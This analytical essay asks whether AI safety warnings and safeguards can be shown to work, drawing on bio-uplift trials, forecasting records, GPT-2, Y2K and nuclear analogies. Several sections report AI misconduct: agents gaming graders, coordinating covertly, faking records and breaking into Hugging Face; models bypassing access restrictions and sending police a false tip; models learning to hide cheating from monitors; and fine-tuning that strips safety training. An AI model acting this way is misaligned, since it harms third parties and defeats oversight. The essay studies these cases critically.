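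Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get a model's help with fraud, and a safeguard reduces their success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping 816 of them. If three-quarters of those 816 can get the same help from another model, and one in ten of the rest would have defrauded somebody, the safeguard has prevented about 20 frauds. If all of them can get the help elsewhere, it has prevented none, however well it does in testing. A test of the safeguard measures only the fall in the success rate. A company may be able to estimate how many people try, but usually nobody knows how many could get the help elsewhere or how many of the rest would have committed fraud.

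Real attackers also keep trying. If each new trick has a 4.4% chance of getting past the filters, someone who tries 50 unrelated tricks has about a 90% chance of getting at least one through.

Sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, allow a comparison of weaker and stronger filters outside the laboratory. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and The New York Times both estimated that Grok had made millions of sexualised images in less than two weeks. Rival services such as ChatGPT and Gemini could also edit photographs but had stronger filters. Some users got round those filters, but no misuse on the same scale became public.

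The people in the photographs were real, so this comparison comes closer than any system card to showing that filters prevent harm. But the services differed in other ways. Grok answered in public, so every image showed other users what it would do. Some people probably went to Grok because its rivals had refused them, in which case the rivals' filters moved some harm to Grok as well as preventing some. A better test would compare the number of images before and after X tightened Grok's rules in mid-January, because the service and most of its users stayed the same. But by then users knew that regulators were investigating, which could also have affected the number.

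Researchers can also remove safeguards from an AI model to see whether the danger returns, without hurting anyone, which they could not do with measles vaccination. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed much of the protection from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The model then complied with many requests it would previously have refused, which shows that its safety training had suppressed the ability to answer them but had not removed it.

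### Did the biological safeguards come too early?

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, including filters to block detailed help with biological and similar weapons and tighter security to stop thieves from copying the model. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but had not established that it was. In a small trial the company had run, people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

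No AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known to have happened since. This is very little evidence that the safeguards worked, because biological attacks were already extremely rare. To find out whether the danger was real, researchers had to test directly whether AI helps a beginner do the laboratory work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the AI models of the time. The study ran between June and August 2025. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

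| Result | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core set of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. People with AI did slightly better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty ranged from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

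Someone who thinks the protections were unnecessary can point out that the models of 2025 did not give beginners the skills of virologists. Anthropic's own trial had measured written plans, and Hong's participants struggled with the physical work. If there was no danger, the filters mainly inconvenienced biologists with legitimate questions.

However, the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. By a standard calculation, AI's true effect could be anywhere from a fall of nine percentage points to a rise of six, and a rise of six would nearly double the completion rate. The trial also doesn't show how much AI would help people with some training, who are more likely to succeed in an attack.

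The case for the precaution rests on what Anthropic knew in May 2025, nine months before the results of Hong's trial came out. Models were improving quickly, and a reliable filter takes time to build and test. The filters affected users immediately, but a refused question is a far smaller harm than the nerve disorder that the 1976 swine flu vaccine caused. Anthropic could also loosen a filter that blocked too much.

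Later risk assessments give this argument some support. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for help with known types of chemical or biological weapon, according to the model's system card. In November it judged that the more powerful Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability. If he is right, a company that waits for a clear result will add its protections too late.

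But these are judgments by the company that issued the original warning, and treating a model as dangerous doesn't show that it is. Repeating Hong's trial with 2026 models and more participants would provide much better evidence. For now, the May 2025 decision looks reasonable, and the protections probably prevented very little harm in their first few months.

The filters may also be useful only for a limited time. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, writing in a personal capacity in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, expects that freely available models will eventually provide the information they block. He therefore sees refusals as a way to "buy time" for other defences, such as faster vaccines, early detection of new viruses, and checks on DNA orders. If so, the value of the filters depends largely on whether anyone builds those defences in the meantime, which is much easier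 to check than the number of attacks that never happened.

### Could preventing small failures make a large one worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety work may do harm even when it succeeds. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so a kind observer should refuse. They argue that a safeguard that prevents an AI failure today likewise gives the system time to become more powerful, which makes the eventual failure worse. The levee effect is similar, because people build more property behind a levee, and a flood that breaches it then does more damage.

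Their argument has four premises:

- A serious AI failure, which they define as one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to occur.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- Safety work makes AI more powerful by the time it first fails.
- Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not do this kind of safety work. The three philosophers offer this as a puzzle, and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to decide which premise is false. They don't object to safety measures in general, since a measure such as sterilising a scalpel does not help make the scalpel more dangerous.

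A safeguard that might prevent a failure can still increase the expected damage, because a delayed failure may be worse. Suppose the damage from a failure doubles every year, and a safeguard delays the first failure from year three to year six. The failure then does eight times as much damage. If the safeguard might also prevent the failure altogether, it reduces the expected damage only if the remaining chance of failure is below one in eight. This standard is demanding, and faster growth in damage makes it harder to meet.

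Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone will meet this standard, because safeguards depend on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators. Each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI strengthens defence as much as attack, attack will sometimes have the advantage, and the later this happens, the more powerful the system will be. This is a serious problem for anyone who believes both that AI's capacity for harm will grow without limit and that failure is inevitable.

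The second premise seems weaker to me as an account of real AI development — 

it takes for granted that the first failure decides how things go. That is true of the climber, who stops climbing once she has broken a few bones. AI developers need not stop. OpenAI released a more capable model four months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. If development continues after a small disaster, the large one may come anyway, and allowing the small one only adds to the number of victims.

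Cappelen and colleagues discuss a version of this objection. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and a rescuer can save only the village. The rescuer should obviously save it, even though this makes the first explosion bigger. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be so certain about AI, and that the destruction of the village might prompt the town to protect itself. Their argument depends on people learning from small disasters. But they also argue that people and institutions would learn too slowly from AI failures to keep up, which would weaken the case for allowing small disasters.

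People sometimes learn from disasters, as Californians did when they voted to pay for levees after New Orleans flooded. They can also learn from failures that hurt nobody. Cryptographers, for example, learned about HAWK's weakness without a single forged signature. Safety work that finds and publishes failures teaches what a small accident would, without the harm. The argument that prevention keeps people from learning is stronger against safeguards that hide failures, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests without recording them. Developers who see few failures may then conclude that a system is safe enough to make more powerful.

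### Why work against deception leaves so little evidence

A flaw like HAWK's leaves the best evidence, because anyone can run the attack again. Filters leave test results and, if the company keeps them, records of what they blocked. Outside investigators could randomly sample the blocked requests and try to find out how many came from people who meant harm. To test a safeguard against minor harms, such as spam, a company could switch it on for a random half of its users and compare the number of complaints from each half.

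Evidence is much harder to find for work against scheming, in which an AI system pretends to follow its instructions while pursuing a goal of its own. Barak thinks current models don't scheme. They cut corners, misread instructions and are sometimes dishonest, but their failures usually relate to the task they were given. Barak can't rule out that more capable models will scheme, and acknowledges that some people think today's models already do and are too good at it for anyone to notice.

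A test that finds no scheming is informative only if it would probably have caught a schemer. Suppose someone puts the chance that a model is scheming at 20%. If the test catches 80% of schemers and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If it catches 10% of schemers and finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 18%.

Researchers can estimate how many scheming models a test would catch by planting the problem themselves, much as programmers tested for the Y2K bug by setting clocks forward to 2000. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's inner workings or training data, did not. The methods can therefore work, but an objective that researchers planted may be easier to find than one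 that arose by accident, and a more capable model may hide it better.

Safety work can make deception harder to see. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide the intention but often still cheated. Anyone who counted only the stated intentions would have thought the training had worked.

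Barak recommends monitoring models throughout their training to improve developers' chances of catching scheming before a model becomes good at hiding it. If developers found scheming in an early version and it disappeared after they changed the training, they could use a saved copy of that version to test whether the change was responsible. They can't do this with systems they haven't built, so work to prevent deception by those systems has left little that anyone can check yet.

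## Have early warnings about AI been borne out?

Warnings are easiest to prove right when people ignore them. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, and 50 are about real dangers that will each cause a disaster unless somebody prevents it. People act on 40 of those 50 and succeed 36 times. That leaves 14 disasters: ten that nobody tried to prevent and four that people tried and failed to prevent. Anyone who judges the experts by counting disasters will conclude that they were right 14% of the time, when they were right half the time. It will also seem that people rarely listen to experts, because nobody tried to prevent ten of the 14 disasters, even though people acted on 40 of the 50 real dangers.

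This selection effect distorts some forecasts about AI much more than others. Hardly anyone tried to stop AI from getting better at mathematics or programming, so forecasts of its abilities can be scored against what it can do now. If anything, such forecasts become more likely to come true because they attract investors. Forecasts of harm are harder to score because developers, regulators and possible victims are all trying to prevent it.

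### Forecasts of what AI could do

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

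| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

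The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list, which offers $1 million per solution. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the listed problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

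Todd chose which forecasts to include, and forecasters did better in a different selection. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exact on FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%). The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

Famous people have a worse record, and they erred in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. By September it had settled five and marked only one correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The other four all overestimated how fast AI would advance, such as the prediction that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But bold predictions with short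 deadlines attract the most attention and are also the most likely to fail, so this sample was bound to look bad.

One of the misses was Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton now admits the mistake and that AI has made workers more productive without eliminating the job. A warning of harm predicts both what a machine will be able to do and what will happen as a result, and a forecaster can be right about the first and wrong about the second. Todd's numbers are good evidence that people who expected AI to become powerful quickly were right, but they don't show that it will do damage.

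### GPT-2, the model that OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any text a user gave it, and declined to publish the full version. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. Headline writers called it too dangerous to release, but OpenAI had called the decision an experiment and said it might not be the right one.

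The company published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer scientists had already published their own copy in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing time.

Sceptics cite GPT-2 as the first false alarm from an AI company, since the model now looks weak and did no noticeable harm. Defenders of the staged release reply that it gave people time to prepare, and that the predicted harms did occur later. People have since used much better models to produce spam, phishing messages and fake news sites in bulk.

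The lack of apparent misuse of GPT-2 before November 2019 can't show whether the warnings were mistaken or the precaution worked, because OpenAI was still withholding the full model. After its release, anyone could download it and use it without supervision, and no wave of misuse followed. If withholding the model had been preventing serious harm, that harm should have appeared then, much as measles returned where vaccination lapsed. Some misuse probably went unnoticed, since it is hard to tell which program wrote a fake review, but a large increase would have been difficult to miss.

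OpenAI's decision to hold GPT-2 back in 2019 probably prevented very little. The company overestimated the danger of that model but correctly predicted the kind of harm that language models would later do. Each side of the debate counts only one of these claims. The later harm doesn't justify the decision, because most of it came after the much more capable models of 2022 and 2023, and a nine-month delay can't have done much to prepare anyone for those.

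### Gaming the score

Some warnings about AI are older and more theoretical. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that capable systems with almost any goal would tend to gather resources and protect themselves, because both help them achieve the goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, described "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score without doing the job its designers intended. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera.

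Neither warning gave a date, so a year without incident could not count against it. But both describe behaviour that people can look for, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 left a great deal to examine. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

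OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

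Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They held off submitting it because they expected a second check, in which another AI would read their records and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Hundreds of agents began looking for ways to fool this checker. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. They used exposed passwords, took control of servers and read private records. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

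| Predicted behaviour | What METR found |
|---|---|
| Gaming the score instead of doing the job | Most activity on the message board in the days before the attack |
| Gathering resources, whatever the goal | Of 100 agents that joined at the peak, 66 showed interest in shared infrastructure or credentials |
| Protecting itself | Some agents took risks that ended their own runs |
| Deceiving people | Agents faked records, but nearly always to fool the automatic scorer |

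The early warnings match the agents' behavior very closely on gaming the score but poorly on self-protection. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from them. Omohundro's argument partly explains this, since a system with nothing left to gain has no reason to protect itself, and many volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own scores. It doesn't explain why so many agents worked on tools that could only help others.

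Deception is harder to judge. METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding anything from humans, but around 7% of the records it examined contained faked commands, which resemble the scheming that people fear. None of the agents tried to alert a human, though many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One of them reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR had to rely heavily on an OpenAI model to read the records, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading, so its finding of little deceptive reasoning is less reliable than the evidence of cheating.

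Some people had also feared that AI would pursue goals of its own. The agents in this incident and in similar incidents at Anthropic seem to have kept working on their assigned tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One Anthropic model stopped an attack when it identified the account it had entered as unrelated to its test.

The break-in became public evidence because prevention had failed. An outage on 4 July led OpenAI to investigate its package store. The company dealt with the flaw that had given agents control of the store, deleted the messages they had left there, and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI had also switched off its filters against hacking to measure what the models could do. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents'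 actions. The incident therefore shows how these models can behave without one of their main safeguards, but it is a poor guide to how often they would behave this way with that safeguard on.

### A false murder tip and other unintended actions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases. Claude models exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required payment or a token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved American government agencies' websites. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact.

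These cases resemble the workarounds theorists had described, but another case in the report does not. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police an invented tip about someone "matching the description", though the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but Anthropic said they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). This case is closer to the 2016 paper's problem of harmful side effects that a designer forgot to forbid.

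Amodei, the first author of that paper, now runs Anthropic, so the company's report is not independent of the people who gave the warning. But outsiders have confirmed parts of the story. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police had received the tip and marked it as spam, and they criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it. Britain's AI Security Institute found more serious behaviour when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with an open internet connection. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs.

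That is 21% of runs, but other counts make such behaviour look extremely rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, after four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The two figures use different standards of seriousness and cover very different situations. Many of the 481 million transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, and the first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million for possible internet access. A low rate across all of a company's work therefore offers little reassurance about giving a model a difficult hacking task and an internet connection.

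Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to the company's lax security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

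The warning that AI systems would game their objectives and work around restrictions has been borne out, because people other than the theorists who gave it have shown that the behaviour is real and can do damage. The same theorists also warned that humans could permanently lose control of such systems. These incidents make one step of that argument more credible but do not test the others.

### The case that this is another false alarm

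Sceptics can point to almost seventy years of failed predictions. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) begins with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did beat the world champion, but 29 years after that deadline. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that a machine far more intelligent than any human would be built before 2000. The Archive shows that eminent researchers have been confidently wrong about AI many times, but it can't show how often forecasters are right, because it includes no successes, only failures and open predictions.

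Other sceptics, such as Smith in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (2026), compare the fear of AI to the millennium bug. The comparison is appealing because many of the people warning about the bug were also selling repairs, and they took the credit when nothing much happened. AI companies also profit from a reputation for building something immensely powerful, and if no catastrophe comes, they can credit their own safeguards.

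Lawson (2026) argues in *The Day After 2* that American warnings about cyberattacks have followed the same script for thirty years: catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterward, unless fear of the scenario makes it act sooner. In Lawson's account, journalists then treat the scenario itself as evidence, and the worry of serious people as a reason for everyone else to worry.

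In 1996 the research organisation RAND published an exercise, "The Day After... in Cyberspace II", in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks against the United States and its own neighbours. Thirty years later the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson observes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. Lawson accepts that people should plan for emergencies, but regards many such exercises as sophisticated marketing, aimed at Congress in the case of AI.

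The thirty quiet years are strong evidence against some versions of the warning but very little evidence against others. If the country's defences had left a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of 30 quiet years in a row would be only about 4%. If they had left a 1% chance, it would be about 74%. So people who kept announcing that an attack was imminent were almost certainly wrong about the danger that remained, but people who warned of a rare disaster may have been right. The Iranian case is better evidence than the quiet years because it tests a prediction about a particular enemy. But American organisations also spent those years improving their defences, and nobody knows what Iran could have done to their networks as they were in 1996.

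Lawson is right that a company's fear of an attack is not evidence that one is coming, just as heavy spending on the millennium bug did not show that the spending was necessary. But the latest warning's resemblance to earlier ones doesn't show that it is false, because the attackers' tools have changed. AI has recently found serious flaws in widely used software such as PHP, and it improved at hacking faster than forecasters expected.

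Testing an AI model that someone has called dangerous is the nearest thing to checking the warning directly. The results so far are mixed. GPT-2 did little harm after it became available to everyone, and a trial of AI's help to novices in a biology laboratory found no significant effect, but the agents at OpenAI did much of what theorists had feared. These results are more useful for judging the next warning than the number of earlier warnings.

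### How AI differs from the millennium bug

| | Millennium bug | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 1 January 2000 | None |
| Repair | Known, and easy to test by setting a clock forward | Safeguards that reduce failures without ending them |
| Comparison groups | Countries, firms and schools that did little | Tests on individual models, but no second world without the safeguards |

People could judge warnings about the millennium bug because the bug had a deadline. Those who had expected civilisation to collapse were proved wrong when 1 January 2000 passed quietly. No single quiet day can disprove warnings about AI, so the bug is a poor reason to feel reassured about AI. For the same reason, someone can repeat a warning about AI for decades without being proved wrong, so sceptics are entitled to demand dates by which the predicted harm should occur.

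An organisation could also know when it had finished fixing the Y2K bug. A bank that had repaired its programs and run them with the clock set to 2000 had good reason to think it was safe. By contrast, after OpenAI dealt with one flaw in its package store in early July 2026, its agents took only about a day to find another way to communicate with each other.

Testing showed before the deadline that the most frightening fear about the millennium bug, mass chip failure, was mistaken. By contrast, tests of AI in 2025 and 2026 have more often found that models were more capable than forecasters had expected.

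The Y2K bug was a real danger to banks but almost none to lifts, so someone who calls AI the new Y2K may be implying, without meaning to, that AI is a real danger in some uses and almost none in others.

Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, thinks people draw the wrong lesson from the Y2K bug by concentrating on doomsday. The fault spread partly through dull technical standards. A 1968 federal standard and a 1971 American national standard both allowed two-digit years. By the 1990s computers ran power grids, telephone networks and banks, so even people who never touched a computer depended on choices programmers had made decades earlier. Banks, telecommunications firms and oil companies are now building AI into their work, so people who refuse to use AI will depend on it anyway. Loeb therefore suggests asking which of today's harmless-looking standards will cause trouble in thirty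 years.

This warning is more modest than most and easier to check. A hospital or bank could switch off its AI services for a day, with staff standing by, and see what stopped working. Chrysler found the problems with its doors and time clocks through a similar test in 1997.

### A warning still open

One recent warning does have a time limit. On 9 October 2026, according to a news report that Lawson discusses, AI companies were rehearsing for the day after a major AI catastrophe. They reportedly expected it within 6 to 12 months, most likely as a cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet access, or even power and water. That period ends around 9 October 2027. No such attack had happened by early December 2026.

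People are already acting on warnings of this kind. *AI 'prepping' for the medium term* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) notes that on 2 December the British authorities advised the public to open a second bank account in case of a cyber shutdown. A columnist had recently described in The New York Times how a family in Brooklyn would get through a week without infrastructure. These precautions would make an attack less painful but can't stop one, so the companies can't use them to explain why an attack never came. Repairs to the software of banks and power stations are different, because they might prevent an attack.

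Agreeing on what counts as success or failure will be much easier now than after the deadline. The warning would come true if an attack cut off banking, internet access, electricity or water for at least a million people for at least a day, and if investigators from outside the AI companies found that the attackers could not have done it on that scale without AI. These thresholds are arbitrary, but without some threshold people will argue about every long outage. An accidental failure would not count, nor would an attack in which criminals only used a chatbot to write their emails.

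A year without serious cyberattacks would count against the warning, especially if badly defended targets had also been spared. Small water companies with old software are the obvious comparison group, because somebody should have tried to attack them if AI had made such attacks easy. If the companies' logs showed no serious attempts, the danger was probably smaller than the forecasters thought, however well the large banks had protected themselves.

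Defenders would need evidence of an attempt to claim that they had prevented an attack. Investigators might find the attackers' software inside a power company's control system before anyone had used it. Or they might test an unrepaired copy of a bank's system and show that attackers could have shut it down through a flaw the bank had fixed, and that attackers had been trying to exploit the same flaw elsewhere. The claim would be stronger still if similar firms that had not fixed the flaw lost their services.

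The companies have not published a probability for their forecast, so it is unclear how much a quiet year should count against it. Suppose they mean a 70% chance of a successful attack that year without new defences, a sceptic says 5%, and an observer thinks each figure is equally likely to be right. If nobody improves the defences and the year is quiet, the observer's belief in the companies' figure should fall from 50% to 24%. If new defences halve the risk on either view, a quiet year should lower that belief only to 40%. A successful attack would raise it to 93% with or without the new defences.

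Much of this evidence could disappear before anyone looks for it. Many organisations delete their security logs after a few months, so someone would have to ask the small water companies to start keeping theirs now.

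## Can a warning of human extinction ever be vindicated?

Some people now warn that AI could cause human extinction, but if it did, nobody would be left to work out who had been right about the danger. After a cyberattack that left a country without power for a week, investigators could do that by examining the logs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) disputes one extinction warning in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. The warning came from Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, who told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years.

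### Four possible outcomes

Suppose, for simplicity, that a real danger kills everyone unless people act, and that acting always works.

| | People act on the warning | People ignore the warning |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | Nothing happens, and the warner seems to have exaggerated | Everyone dies, and nobody is left to give credit |
| There is no danger | Nothing happens, and the precautions seem to have worked or to have been a waste | Nothing happens, and the warner looks foolish |

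Someone who warns of human extinction can look wrong in every case that leaves survivors. An engineer who warns about a weak levee earns credit if the town does nothing and the levee breaks, but if people ignore a warning of extinction and it comes true, nobody is left to credit the person who gave it.

Nobody could live to see a warning of human extinction come true, however accurate such warnings were. Sceptics therefore cannot discredit these warnings by pointing out that none has come true. People who give the warnings cannot use this fact as support either, because nobody would have seen a warning about an imaginary danger come true.

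Unless prevention was certain to work, each year that humanity survives is at least slight evidence against a warning of extinction. The same is true of any warning when the predicted disaster doesn't happen.

When the danger is real and people act, a warner may still be vindicated if prevention leaves enough evidence. If astronomers deflected a large asteroid, as in Kind's story, people would still be alive to learn from its orbit that the warning of extinction had been right.

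### Could the warners claim to be "90 percent right"?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) objects to the claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade. If humanity is still here in ten years, Mueller writes, the claim's proponents can announce that they were "90 percent right".

They would have little to boast about. By the squared-error score, a 10% forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.01, while a forecast of 0% scores a perfect 0. The alarmed would therefore have done worse than the sceptics, but only very slightly. Bayes' rule gives a similar result for an observer who begins undecided between the claimed risk and no risk at all:

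| Claimed risk of extinction within ten years | Belief in the claim after ten years of survival (from 50%) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

Ten years of survival would come close to refuting an estimate that put the risk over that decade at 90%, provided that nobody had done anything to reduce it. Refuting an estimate of a steady 10% per decade as thoroughly would take about 220 years. Mueller is therefore right that survival can't settle the more modest claim within anyone's lifetime.

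Coxon's "might" is even harder to test, because it doesn't come with a number. Marcus's headline denies a much stronger claim, that AI is going to kill all humans by 2030. If people are still here in 2031, that will prove Marcus right without proving Coxon wrong.

Someone who believes the risk is 10% ought to say 10%, so a modest forecast isn't necessarily evasive. Mueller's complaint is stronger against alarming forecasts as a group. After the First World War, the British prime minister and many others said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Mueller also lists later alarms about nuclear war, the rise of Japan and China, and terrorism. If people had issued 20 independent warnings, each accurately giving a 10% chance of extinction, humanity would have had only about a 12% chance of surviving all 20 dangers. Survival would then be fairly good evidence that such warnings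 are too high on average, though it wouldn't refute any individual warning.

But most of the alarms on Mueller's list were about war or the fall of a civilisation rather than extinction. They came from different people reasoning about different dangers, so the mistakes of those who feared Japan are weak evidence about AI.

### Eighty years without nuclear war

People have been warning about nuclear war for much longer than about AI. Mueller (2018) collected some of their predictions in an earlier essay for *Foreign Affairs*. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would see either the end of human life, a return to barbarism, or a single world government. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war, and added, "I do not believe that anything can be done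 to prevent it."

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. Russell's deadline passed without any of the three outcomes. Morgenthau gave no deadline, but the 47 years since the prediction are strong evidence against it. Even if "ineluctably" meant a risk of only 5% a year, the chance of 47 years without nuclear war would be about 9%. Morgenthau's defenders can't credit prevention for the absence of nuclear war, because Morgenthau said prevention was impossible.

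Mueller quotes Jonathan Schell's 1982 bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* alongside Morgenthau's warning, but Schell's is a different kind of warning. He wrote that people would soon choose between sinking "into the final coma" and ridding the world of nuclear weapons, and said "I trust and believe" that they would do the second. They have done neither. Governments have scrapped most of the warheads that existed in the 1980s but kept thousands. Schell was wrong that the world had to choose so soon, but the absence of nuclear war since then can't show how dangerous it was to put off the choice.

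One explanation for the absence of nuclear war is deterrence, in which each side held back because it feared the other's weapons. Winston Churchill predicted in 1955 that safety would be "the sturdy child of terror". Morning Star's *This Hiroshima Day, we are closer than ever to nuclear war* (2026) similarly credits the horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki with preventing a repetition so far. On either view, the danger was real and fear of it helped keep people safe.

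Mueller thinks nuclear weapons were hardly needed to keep the peace, because the Second World War had already taught the great powers to avoid another. The historian Vojtech Mastny examined the Warsaw Pact's war plans and found that all assumed NATO would attack first. The plans are good evidence that the Soviet Union did not intend to start a war, but weaker evidence about the risk of an unintended one. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Bunn (2026) worries mainly about escalation, accidents, false information and miscalculation in a crisis.

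Others credit luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine to make it surface, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. Two of its senior officers wanted to fire the torpedo, and a third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. According to Nautilus, former secretary of state Dean Acheson said "plain dumb luck" had got the world through the crisis. Pelopidas (2020) argues in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* that political and military leaders have long acknowledged this kind of luck but scholars have not accounted for it.

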